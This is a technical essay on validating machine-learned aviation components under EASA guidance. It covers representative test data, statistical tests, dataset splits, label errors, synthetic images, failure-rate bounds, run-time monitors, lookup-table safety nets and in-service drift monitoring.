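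Reweighting removes this distortion. The team calculates the failure rate in each condition, multiplies it by that condition's share of real operation, and adds the results. For an operation with 30 per cent haze, three test sets of 1,000 images would typically give:

| Hazy images in the test set | Unweighted failure rate | Reweighted failure rate | Standard error of the reweighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
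| 50 | 2.9% | 7.4% | 1.7 points |
| 300 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.8 points |
| 500 | 11.0% | 7.4% | 0.7 points |

The set with 500 hazy images gives the most precise estimate, even though its mix of conditions does not match real operation. A team can therefore sample dangerous conditions heavily, as long as it records the condition of every image and knows how common each condition is in service.

Reweighting cannot help if a condition has no images. It also corrects only the proportions that the team has recorded. If all the hazy images show thin haze, giving them more weight does not show how the detector performs in thick haze. Large weights also magnify mistakes. In the set with 50 hazy images, mislabeling one of them can change the estimated failure rate by 0.6 percentage points.

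Developers can oversample in training too, but the altered proportions may affect the trained model. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a camera-based landing system that Daedalean developed and flew in a joint project with the FAA. The team rotated training images at random to add variety, whereas the aircraft in the real recordings usually flew with its wings level. The network's vertical estimates were slightly biased on recorded images kept out of training, which the team attributed to this difference.

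### Tests for measurable parameters

In DM-07-2, one of its anticipated means of compliance, EASA describes representative data as sampled "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently". Here, "uniformly" means that the sample follows the operational distribution, not that it is spread evenly across the ODD. EASA suggests standard statistical tests for simple parameters such as altitude, time of day or image brightness.

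The chi-square test suits parameters with separate categories. It compares the observed number of images in each category, O, with the number expected from operation, E, and adds up (O − E)²/E. Suppose a team expects 30 per cent haze and has 200 images, 48 of them hazy. The expected numbers are 60 hazy and 140 clear:

χ² = (48 − 60)²/60 + (152 − 140)²/140 = 2.40 + 1.03 = 3.43

With two categories, the usual limit for χ² is 3.84, which matching data would exceed only 5 per cent of the time. The data fall below this limit and pass. But haze in 24 per cent of the images gives a failure rate of 6.3 per cent instead of 7.4, so a data set can pass and still understate the failure rate by 1.1 percentage points. With 2,000 images and the same share of haze, χ² would be 34.3 and the data would clearly fail.

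A pass may therefore mean only that the data set is small, while a very large set can fail because of a trivial difference. A tolerance tied to safety is more useful. In this example, each percentage point of haze changes the failure rate by 0.18 points. To keep the error in the failure rate within half a point, the share of haze must be within about 2.8 points of its true value.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test suits continuous parameters such as distance. It compares the share of images taken at or below each distance with the share expected in operation, and the largest gap is called D. For a sample of n images, the usual limit on D is about 1.36/√n, or 0.068 for 400 images. If 60 per cent of those images come from within 2,500 metres of the runway and the expected share is 50 per cent, D is at least 0.10 and the data fail the test.

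Testing each parameter separately can miss errors in how the parameters combine. Cima and colleagues recall a story, which they call folklore, about a tank detector that had learned to recognise the time of day. Suppose half of its images contained tanks and half were taken in the morning, as expected, but every tank appeared in a morning image. Both parameters would pass their own tests. A chi-square test on the four combinations of time of day and tank presence would reveal the problem.

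### Why these tests are too shallow for images

EASA warns that simple parameters may be "too shallow" for images, because nobody can codify every possible background. A brightness test, for example, reduces all the numbers in an image to one. Cima and colleagues point out that if the full images follow the operational distribution, such a summary must follow it too, but a matching summary does not imply that the images match. A set of coastal approaches and a set of city approaches could have identical brightness. A brightness test can therefore provide evidence of a mismatch, but passing it does not show that the rest of the image content matches.

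Measurements such as brightness and contrast are still worth checking, as long as they come from the aircraft's own camera. Daedalean's camera had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of five milliseconds, so in poor light its images were darker than the scene appeared to people on board. A pilot's note of the lighting would not have described the images the network received. Software can brighten a dark image to a standard level but cannot restore detail the camera never captured, so the team should record the brightness before any such correction.

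Other methods compress each image into a short list of numbers that retains more of its content. An autoencoder, for example, is a neural network trained to compress an image and then rebuild it. The difference between the original and the rebuilt image indicates how much the compression lost. Cima and colleagues note that engineers can state how altitude should vary in operation but may be unable to do so for an autoencoder's compressed numbers.

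### The distribution discriminator

In their first joint report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), EASA and Daedalean proposed a general way to judge such methods. They treat any check of representativeness as a function D, the distribution discriminator. It takes a data set and returns the probability that the set comes from the operational distribution. D has to meet two opposite requirements:

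1. For data sets that do come from the operational distribution, the probability is high.
2. For data sets that do not, the probability is low.

D can meet both requirements only by distinguishing the two kinds of data. A function that always returned 1 would meet only the high-probability requirement, and one that always returned 0 would meet only the low-probability requirement. The framework works with any type of data and any statistical method, and an applicant can test D without labelling any images. EASA leaves the required level of significance to each project.

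Examples for testing the discriminator D are hard to choose. If the only unrepresentative sets are night images, a function that measures brightness will pass, and it may then accept a daytime set with no wet runways. The applicant should include sets that differ subtly from operation, for instance by missing one airport or having the wrong proportion of haze. The applicant also needs some data known to come from the operational distribution, so the discriminator cannot establish what that distribution is.

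Using a similar function to clean a data set is risky, because deleting every image it rejects could remove some of the hardest cases from the test. Balduzzi and colleagues built a monitor that checked single images and separated valid runway images from false detections well. In the examples they show, however, the valid images it wrongly rejected contained runways that were very distant, very close or hard to see.

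### Entropy and similarity

The MLEAP project examined two further methods for complex data. One is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a collection is. The entropy of the background is 0 bits if every image has the same kind of background, and 3 bits if eight kinds are equally common. EASA suggests that entropy could reveal parts of a data set that probably have too few examples for their complexity. For instance, approaches over a city vary more than approaches over the sea, so 500 images may be enough to represent the sea but not the city. The result depends on what the team measures, because entropy calculated from pixel values also rises when the camera adds random noise, which contributes no new scenery.

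Sample similarity measures how closely the items in one data set resemble those in another, typically the training and test sets. Low similarity suggests that the sets follow different distributions. When similarity is high, both sets may represent real operation well, but they may also contain near-copies of the same images or differ from real operation in the same way.

The MLEAP Consortium concluded that more than fifteen factors influence both the representativeness and the completeness of data, and that no method isolated even a few of them. In 2026, Werner and colleagues still found no regulatory guidelines on which tools to use for EASA's objectives. An applicant therefore has to justify its choice of method as well as the result.

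### Frames from the same flight

All these checks assume that the test images are independent of the training images and of one another. For safety-related uses, DM-07-5 bars the test set from sharing data points with the training or validation set, but neighbouring video frames are separate data points, so this rule does not exclude them.

Balduzzi and colleagues measured how much the choice of split matters. They evaluated one network on images withheld in different ways, and compared its estimate of where the runway begins with the label:

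| Images withheld from training | Median error (pixels) | Error exceeded on 5% of images (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Random frames from the training recordings | 1.6 | 18.3 |
| Whole approaches at Buochs, Switzerland | 1.1 | 31.9 |
| Whole approaches in Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 |
| Whole approaches at Brno, Czech Republic | 5.8 | 51.6 |
| All approaches to certain runways | 17.3 | 312.5 |

The median error was about eleven times as large on unfamiliar runways as on random frames. The team concluded that the network had memorised aspects of the runways in its training data. These figures come from an intermediate stage of training, and some of the unfamiliar runways may have been harder, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference.

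Testing on the random frames also failed to reveal a fault in the network's estimates of its own uncertainty. If those estimates were right, about 68 per cent of errors would fall within one reported standard deviation. For the start of the runway, 76 per cent did so on random frames, but only 27 per cent on unfamiliar runways. A landing system that relied on these estimates would have underestimated the network's errors on unfamiliar runways.

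How the data should be split between training and testing depends on the claim the applicant wants to make. If the ODD lists particular runways and the training data include all of them, withholding whole approaches from training is reasonable. If the detector has to work at any airport, the test airports must be absent from the training data, as they are in LARD 2.0. Paul and colleagues trained and tested their network on images of the same simulated runway, so their results cannot show how it would perform on another.

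Frames within the test set also depend on one another. In Daedalean's recordings, the network's errors remained correlated for about three seconds. At six frames per second, a 90-second approach yields 540 images but only about 30 independent measurements of error. Even 30 is too high, because all the measurements come from one runway in the same weather. A chi-square test that counted the 540 frames separately would overstate the team's evidence about haze.

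Selecting data after seeing the results also weakens the case that the data match real operation. Balduzzi and colleagues left one runway, where the network's errors were biased, out of their example calculation of a performance guarantee. They disclosed this, and the calculation was only an illustration. But the guarantee was meant to extend to arbitrary runways, and the omission removed direct evidence about how the network behaves on such a runway.

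A team has to know where each image came from to enforce a split between training and test data. DM-07-4 requires an unambiguous trace from every data set back to its source, with reproducible processing steps. Daedalean identified each set of files by a checksum and recorded the checksums of its sources. A program can use such a record to check that no flight or airport contributes to both training and test data.

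### Errors in the labels

Wrong labels limit how accurately a test can measure performance. If 1 per cent of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect detector appears to fail on about 1 per cent of images. DM-07-3 lists annotation among the sources of error that an applicant should identify, and EASA asks for special attention to the labels used as the "ground truth".

Daedalean had people label more than 200,000 real images, at roughly 20 seconds each. A separate team inspected a small random sample from each batch and could accept or reject the whole batch, but could not correct individual labels. This rule is sensible because correcting only the sample would leave the same kinds of mistake in the images that nobody inspected. However, if 1 per cent of the labels in a large batch are wrong, a random sample of 300 still has about a 5 per cent chance of containing no errors.

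Reviewers can also check the images where the model and the label disagree most. Balduzzi and colleagues found a labelling mistake this way, in an image where the network had been right. But if reviewers correct only such cases, the measured performance can only improve, because they never examine wrong labels that the model reproduces. They should also inspect an equal number of images where the two agree.

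Detecting systematic errors requires an independent source, such as GPS tracks or a runway survey, and that source needs checking too. During one of Daedalean's test flights, incorrect entries in a runway database made the landing guidance slightly inaccurate. The problem persists, since Bougacha and colleagues had to correct database errors for LARD 2.0. Only a degradation trial would show how much such errors change a detector's test score.

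### Synthetic images and real cameras

Ducoffe and colleagues say that collecting enough representative real-world data is a major challenge, which is why LARD relies mainly on synthetic images. EASA accepts synthetic images, but DM-07-5 states that the test set should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. EASA makes an exception for surrogate models, which reproduce an existing calculation. A network that replaces the ACAS Xu tables can be tested entirely on data from those tables, because they define the right answer.

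Synthetic data carry less risk in training than in testing, because a test on real images can reveal whether unrealistic training images harmed the model. If the test images are unrealistic, the score is wrong, and later development steps may not expose the error.

Measurements support this caution about synthetic images. On randomly withheld frames, Daedalean's network had a median error of 0.8 pixels on synthetic images and 1.6 on real ones. The synthetic labels were exact, which may explain part of the difference. The project therefore kept synthetic images in a separate validation set, so their lower errors could not improve the result for real images. Chigot and colleagues improved performance at night with synthetic images, which supports using them in training, but they could establish the improvement only because they had real night photographs for the test.

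Before using synthetic images as test evidence, an applicant could recreate several hundred real approaches in the simulator, with the same positions, sunlight and weather, and compare the detector's errors on each pair of real and simulated images. Close agreement would make the simulator's results more credible for similar conditions that the applicant could not test in flight. It would provide little evidence about a condition with different physics, such as ice on the camera window.

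Real images can also differ from those seen in operation because they come from a different camera, an example DM-07-3 gives. Daedalean used the same cameras as the operational system and saved their images uncompressed, but allowed other parts of its recording equipment to vary. An applicant who changes the camera after collecting the data has to repeat the comparison between the test images and operation.

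### Where the reference distribution comes from

Every method so far compares the data with a reference, but a new function has no operational record to use as one. Balduzzi and colleagues say that engineers should derive the joint distribution of the parameters from the concept of operations. That document may specify the permitted airports and weather, but it rarely gives their frequencies. An applicant can estimate these from flight schedules, radar tracks and airport weather reports, and should combine the records hour by hour. At an airport where fog usually forms at dawn, multiplying the yearly share of fog by the yearly share of early-morning arrivals would underestimate how often the two coincide.

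Test flights are a poor substitute for data from real operation because crews choose when and how to fly them. Most of Daedalean's images came from ordinary approach paths, which probably resemble those in normal operation. Daedalean had few images taken in poor weather, and none from deserts or of runways wider than 50 metres. It had not yet estimated the distribution of conditions in real operation, so it could describe these gaps but not say how much its data differed from real use.

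Even perfect records of present traffic may mislead, because crews may use a new function more in some conditions than in others. Suppose haze affects 5 per cent of all approaches today. If crews switch on the runway detector for every hazy approach but for only one clear approach in eight, haze will account for about 30 per cent of its use. If the detector also fails more often in haze, its failure rate could be 2.9 per cent on a test set that matches today's traffic but 7.4 per cent in use. Recording images on aircraft in service, without showing the detector's output to the crew, would provide realistic scenery and weather but would not show how crews will choose to use the system.

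An applicant can rely less on a single forecast by calculating the result for a range of plausible forecasts. The detector's failure rate rises from 3.8 per cent when haze is present on 10 per cent of approaches to 9.2 per cent when it is present on 40 per cent. If the safety assessment allows 5 per cent, the detector meets the limit only while haze is present on less than about 17 per cent of approaches. The applicant should state the 17 per cent figure as an assumption and give the operator a way to monitor how often haze occurs.

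A stricter alternative is to apply the 5 per cent limit to clear and hazy approaches separately. This detector would then fail, because its failure rate in haze is 20 per cent whatever the average. A detector that met the limit in both conditions would meet it in any mixture of the two, so the applicant would no longer need to predict how often haze occurs. The applicant must still show that the images within each condition resemble the ones that crews will encounter.

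## How much safety can this evidence support?

If the test data match real operation, an applicant can use them to put a limit on how often the component will fail. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, the applicant needs enough failure-free trials to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

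(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Certification guidance for large aircraft links the severity of a failure to an acceptable average probability per flight hour. If each hour counts as one trial, the amount of testing rises steeply with severity:

| Worst effect of a failure | Design assurance level | Acceptable probability per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
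| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would log the hours needed for level C in one year. It would take 100 years for level B and 10,000 years for level A.

These are minimum figures. A single failure during the test raises the number of trials required from 3/p to about 4.7/p. To have a good chance of passing, the component needs a true failure rate well below p. If its rate is half of p, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3/p trials without a failure.

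### How an error in the ODD voids the figure

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they follow the distribution of conditions in operation, that the ODD is valid, and that the team notices every failure.

Video violates the first assumption because frames from the same approach are not independent. At six frames per second, 300,000 frames come from only about 556 approaches of 90 seconds each. If each approach counts as one independent trial, a perfect score on all the frames shows a failure rate below about one in 185 approaches, not one in 100,000 frames.

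An error in the ODD does more damage, because additional testing cannot repair it. Let ω be the share of operations that take place in conditions the ODD omits, and q the failure rate in those conditions. The overall failure rate is:

(1 − ω) × p + ω × q

Suppose the runway detector passes 300,000 independent dry approaches without a failure, so the applicant claims a failure rate below one in 100,000. In service, 5 per cent of approaches are to wet runways, and the detector fails on one in 100 of those. Wet-runway failures alone then occur on 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000, of all approaches, which is 50 times the claimed limit. Further testing on dry runways, however extensive, would not change that rate.

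The formula also implies that, if the detector might always fail in an unlisted condition, the applicant can claim a failure rate of one in a billion only if such conditions arise less than once in a billion approaches. No search for missing parameters can show that they are that rare.

EASA distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, and a quantitative safety assessment has to allow for it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, including an ODD that needs further refinement. EASA addresses it through the learning assurance objectives and does not require a numerical estimate of it. This is sensible, since nobody can calculate ω for conditions nobody has identified, but a calculated failure rate therefore leaves out the uncertainty about the ODD.

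### Generalisation bounds

Objective LM-04 requires a limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on its development data and its average error on new data. EASA accepts two ways to establish this limit, one based on testing and the other on the model's complexity.

The testing route can use Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages. For n independent test samples, the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than ε with a probability of at most δ if:

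n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ 2ε²

The inequality holds for any distribution, provided that the test samples and the operational inputs both follow it. Because it is so general, it requires many samples when failures are rare. If testing finds no errors, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 18 billion samples with the inequality, compared with 300,000 with the failure-free calculation.

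The complexity route uses the training data, so it has to allow for the possibility that developers picked a model that happened to fit those data. If they could have picked any of M models, the limit on the gap becomes:

ε = √[(ln M + ln(2/δ)) ÷ 2n]

Even a small network with 10,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. With 100,000 training images, ε is about 1.05, which means the model's error rate on new data can exceed its training error rate by at most 105 percentage points. This is true of every model, since no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing the limit to one percentage point would take about 1.1 billion images.

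Tighter bounds than this one exist, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* notes that EASA acknowledges such bounds are typically too loose for large networks. The proposed Issue 03 splits LM-04 into two objectives, one for a bound derived in advance and one for a bound established after training.

A usable bound on the gap between measured and true performance gives the applicant a margin. If a detector may miss at most 12 per cent of images and the gap could be 2 points, its measured miss rate must be 10 per cent or lower. When the margin is too large to be practical, EASA suggests constraining the learning process further or changing the system's architecture.

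The bound covers only the average error over all inputs. A detector with an average error of 1 per cent over 100 equally busy airports might fail on every approach to one of them. EASA therefore also asks applicants to find the regions of the ODD where errors are concentrated and to deal with each one, for example by restricting the component's use there.

### From errors per image to failures per flight

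A system usually combines many images before it acts, so an error rate per image does not translate directly into a failure rate per flight hour. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives one rate from the other for an experimental system that warns a taxiing crew about no-entry signs.

The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, and the system has to detect a sign from up to 85 metres away. The aircraft covers about 66 of those metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and the braking. This leaves roughly 1.2 seconds for a neural network to process 12 images. Conventional software confirms the sign if the network has found it in at least six of them.

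Pai works from the safety assessment down to the network:

1. A malfunction of the warning has a minor effect, so the acceptable rate is one in 1,000 flight hours.
2. The safety assessment allots 4 in 10,000 flights to missed signs.
3. An aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight, which leaves 2 in 10,000 for each sign.
4. The system misses a sign when the network misses it in seven or more of the 12 images. If m is the chance of a miss in one image and the images are independent, the chance of missing the sign is the sum of C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ for i from 7 to 12, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12.
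5. This sum reaches 2 in 10,000 when m is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives about 0.5 in 10,000.
6. For the test, Pai takes half the difference between 0.124 and 0.1 as the tolerance ε and 0.001 as δ. Hoeffding's inequality then requires 26,393 independent images.

A network that misses one image in ten can therefore be good enough for this function. Someone who read that figure as a failure rate per flight would wrongly reject the network.

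The opposite mistake is more dangerous. The 12 images are about a tenth of a second apart, so glare that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, the network finds the sign in all 12 images or in none. The chance of missing it is then 0.1, which is 500 times the limit, even though the network still meets its per-image requirement.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, and defends assuming independence for setting requirements but not for verifying them. The team therefore has to test the finished component on realistic image sequences as well as meet the requirement for single images. The team can check the component directly by counting signs. To show a failure rate below 2 in 10,000, it needs about 15,000 independent encounters with signs and no failures.

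Pai's requirements also cover only missed signs, and Pai says that leaving out false detections makes them too optimistic. The permitted failure rate is fairly high only because the system backs up the pilot, who is still the main protection. If the same network controlled the brakes without a pilot watching, the safety assessment would allow far fewer failures.

### Should the limit stay at level C?

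EASA says it will initially refuse ML constituents with items at level A or B because it has little operational experience with its own guidance and still lacks means of compliance for some of the demanding objectives at those levels. The draft industry standard stops at level C because the committee could not agree on initial guidance for levels A and B, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues.

The figures for failure-free hours support the limit, although neither body gives them as its reason. A large fleet could demonstrate a level C rate within a year or so, but no realistic test programme could demonstrate a level B rate. Redundancy also helps less than usual. If two networks each fail independently once in 1,000 approaches, both fail together once in a million. But if both fail in an unlisted condition that occurs once in 10,000 approaches, they fail together at least that often. EASA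 therefore wants applicants to check that the errors of supposedly independent items are uncorrelated.

Nobody tests conventional level A software for three billion hours either. Pai points out that software standards deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on disciplined development. Demanding statistical proof only from machine learning would therefore be a double standard. But training removes the conventional trace from requirements to code, so the lack of test hours leaves a larger gap in the evidence for a neural network until learning assurance offers something of comparable strength.

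A ban at the upper levels could also delay safety improvements. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA says that some AI applications enable improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. The safety loss is smaller where a system can deliver most of the benefit as an adviser at level C or D, with the crew or conventional equipment still responsible for the critical decision.

The most persuasive objection to the limit is that it treats all learned components alike. Engineers can check every case for a network that compresses a finite table, but not for a camera-based detector. The limit is well founded for perception, but the reasons for it are much weaker for table compression, provided that the applicant can also validate the table. EASA says it will revisit the limit as experience grows, and it could reasonably start with table compression.

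### Monitors

Since testing cannot cover all the risk, other parts of the system have to carry some of it. EASA expects a combination of three measures:

- monitoring that detects when an input lies outside the ODD or the OD;
- functions that let the ML constituent keep delivering the intended behaviour outside the ODD;
- functions that keep the system safe outside the OD, where it cannot perform its task and has to alert the crew.

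A monitor can let an applicant support a strong safety claim by combining two weaker ones. Suppose a detector gives a dangerous output once in 100,000 approaches, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of those outputs. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the type of failure, only one approach in 10 million produces an undetected dangerous output. The applicant could support the first claim with 300,000 failure-free approaches, and the second by showing that the monitor caught all of about 300 independent dangerous outputs. Testing the combined claim directly would take 30 million approaches.

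However, a detector this good would produce only about three dangerous outputs in 300,000 approaches. The team would have to create the other failures needed to test the monitor, for example by adding blur or glare to images, and a monitor that catches artificial failures may miss natural ones.

For a component with a few numerical inputs, an ODD monitor can compare each value with its limits and check the dependencies between values. As the wet-runway example showed, the monitor does not protect against a missing parameter.

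Images need a different approach, such as an out-of-distribution detector, which estimates how much an input differs from the training data without using a list of conditions. Among the techniques Dario and colleagues cite, one compares the network's internal representation of an image with the most similar training examples, and another calculates an "energy" score from the network's raw outputs. Such a detector might flag a wet runway even though the ODD has no entry for water, but it might also miss one because unusual conditions do not always produce unusual representations.

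An out-of-distribution detector also can't identify familiar data that the model handles badly. The ACAS Xu networks often disagreed with their tables on situations that were in their training data, and a detector would not be expected to reject those inputs.

False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Suppose one approach in 1,000 involves an unfamiliar condition, and a monitor flags 95 per cent of those approaches but also 1 per cent of ordinary ones. In a million approaches, it would raise 950 justified alarms and 9,990 false ones. Crews who find that about nine alarms in ten are false may start to ignore them all. If the developers raise the alarm threshold to prevent this, the monitor will miss more of the unfamiliar conditions.

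The US report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* assessed run-time monitoring and contingency plans as ways to reduce risk. It still found that better methods were needed to manage uncertainty in the models.

### Safety nets

A conventional safety net can give a firmer guarantee, but only for some functions. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes one for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. As with ACAS Xu, complete tables define the correct advice but take up too much memory. The researchers built the safety net as follows:

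1. Train neural networks to reproduce the tables.
2. Run the networks on every entry and compare their advice with the original.
3. Store the correct advice for each entry that a network gets wrong in a small lookup table.
4. In flight, search the small table first, and use the network only if the table has no entry.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
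| Entries the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Total size | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

The full tables would need at least 4 GiB. The combined system gives the right advice for every entry, however poor the networks are, because a worse network only makes the lookup table larger. Because the data set contains every case, the researchers could use all of it for both training and testing, which would normally be a serious error. The network has no new cases to generalise to, so the generalisation gap is zero and the result satisfies LM-04 without any statistics.

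The guarantee applies only to the entries in the table. Real positions fall between them, and the system rounds each one to the nearest entry. HCAS has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the direction by up to 4.5 degrees, or about 785 feet sideways at a distance of 10,000 feet. The original systems interpolate between entries instead. For an earlier safety net, other researchers verified whole regions of the input space, but only for one pair of speeds and for aircraft already at their closest point.

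The guarantee is also limited by the table's domain. HCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, while the standard for the full system covers speeds up to 600 knots. At other speeds, a safety net for HCAS would reproduce advice calculated for the wrong speed. A table covering the full range would be much larger. The researchers estimate about 1.2 billion states for each part of the horizontal system, compared with 53,792 in HCAS, so their memory figures do not show that a production version would fit.

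This method cannot protect a runway detector, because no table lists every possible image with its correct label. A camera-based system needs a different kind of backup, such as satellite guidance or a crew who can see the runway. Each measure leaves some validation errors uncovered:

| Measure | What it can catch | Validation errors it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | Listed parameters outside their limits | A missing parameter, a wrong limit or a missed dependency |
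| Out-of-distribution detector | Inputs unlike the training data, including some unlisted conditions | Wrong label definitions, and familiar conditions that the model handles badly |
| Lookup-table safety net | Every disagreement with the table at its entries | Wrong advice in the table, a range that is too narrow, or entries too far apart |
| Independent conventional backup | Errors that make the two outputs disagree | An assumption that both functions share, as in the Ariane 5 navigation units |

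An applicant can combine measures so that one covers what another misses, but none of them corrects a wrong intended function. If the requirements specify the wrong runway corners, a monitor built to meet them will accept those corners.

### Drift and renewed validation

A failure rate measured before certification applies only as long as operating conditions resemble the test data. Pai notes that a network's miss rate can change when the distribution of its inputs drifts, even though the network is frozen. Inputs might drift because an airline adds airports in a foggier region or because airports switch to a new type of runway light.

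EASA's objectives SA-02 and SA-03 require the applicant to plan before approval how to monitor the system in service. Under SA-02, the applicant decides which data the system will record, including data that can reveal a shift in the distribution. Under SA-03, the applicant sets metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to check that the design assumptions still hold. EASA suggests updating the original safety analysis with in-service data to see whether the safety margin is shrinking.

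The smaller the change, the longer the evaluation period has to be. In the earlier haze example, the detector met its limit only while haze affected less than about 17 per cent of approaches. If an operator records haze on 20 of 100 approaches, the excess could easily be due to chance. If it records haze on 200 of 1,000, the rate is about two and a half standard errors above 17 per cent, and the operator should act.

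Waiting for failures is a poor way to detect drift in a reliable component. If the failure rate rises from one in 100,000 approaches to one in 10,000, a fleet that makes 10,000 approaches a year will have about one failure in the first year. A change in image brightness or the number of monitor alarms could appear within weeks. These signals will miss some kinds of drift, so the operator should also compare a sample of the component's outputs with an independent source, such as recorded GPS positions.

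The applicant should agree in advance which events will reopen the validation and how much work each one requires. A practical list might be:

| Event | Work to repeat |
|---|---|
| Conditions become more or less frequent | Recalculate the failure rate with the new frequencies |
| A listed parameter exceeds its range in service | Validate the range again and test the added region |
| A failure or alarm points to an unlisted condition | Search for missing parameters, then revise the ODD and the DQRs |
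| The aircraft gets a new camera or camera mount | Validate the sensor parameters and compare new images with the test data |
| The model moves to a new processor | Analyse the impact and repeat the affected tests |
| Developers retrain the model | Test the whole ODD again and review limits that depended on the old model |

Bezzecchi and colleagues confirm that an impact analysis is needed when the processor or the development environment changes, because the earlier approval does not automatically carry over. The ODD will often remain valid after such a change. Discovering a condition that the ODD does not list is more serious, because it contradicts the original claim that the ODD was complete. The applicant may have to restrict the component's use while it investigates, and should ask why the earlier search missed the condition, since other omissions may have the same cause.

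Retraining also resets the count of failure-free trials to zero, because those trials tested a different model. Instead of flying them all again, the team can replay recorded approaches through the new model, as long as nobody used those recordings to train or select it. Replay works for a component that only observes, such as a runway detector, but is less suitable for one that steers the aircraft, because a different output would have changed the images that followed.
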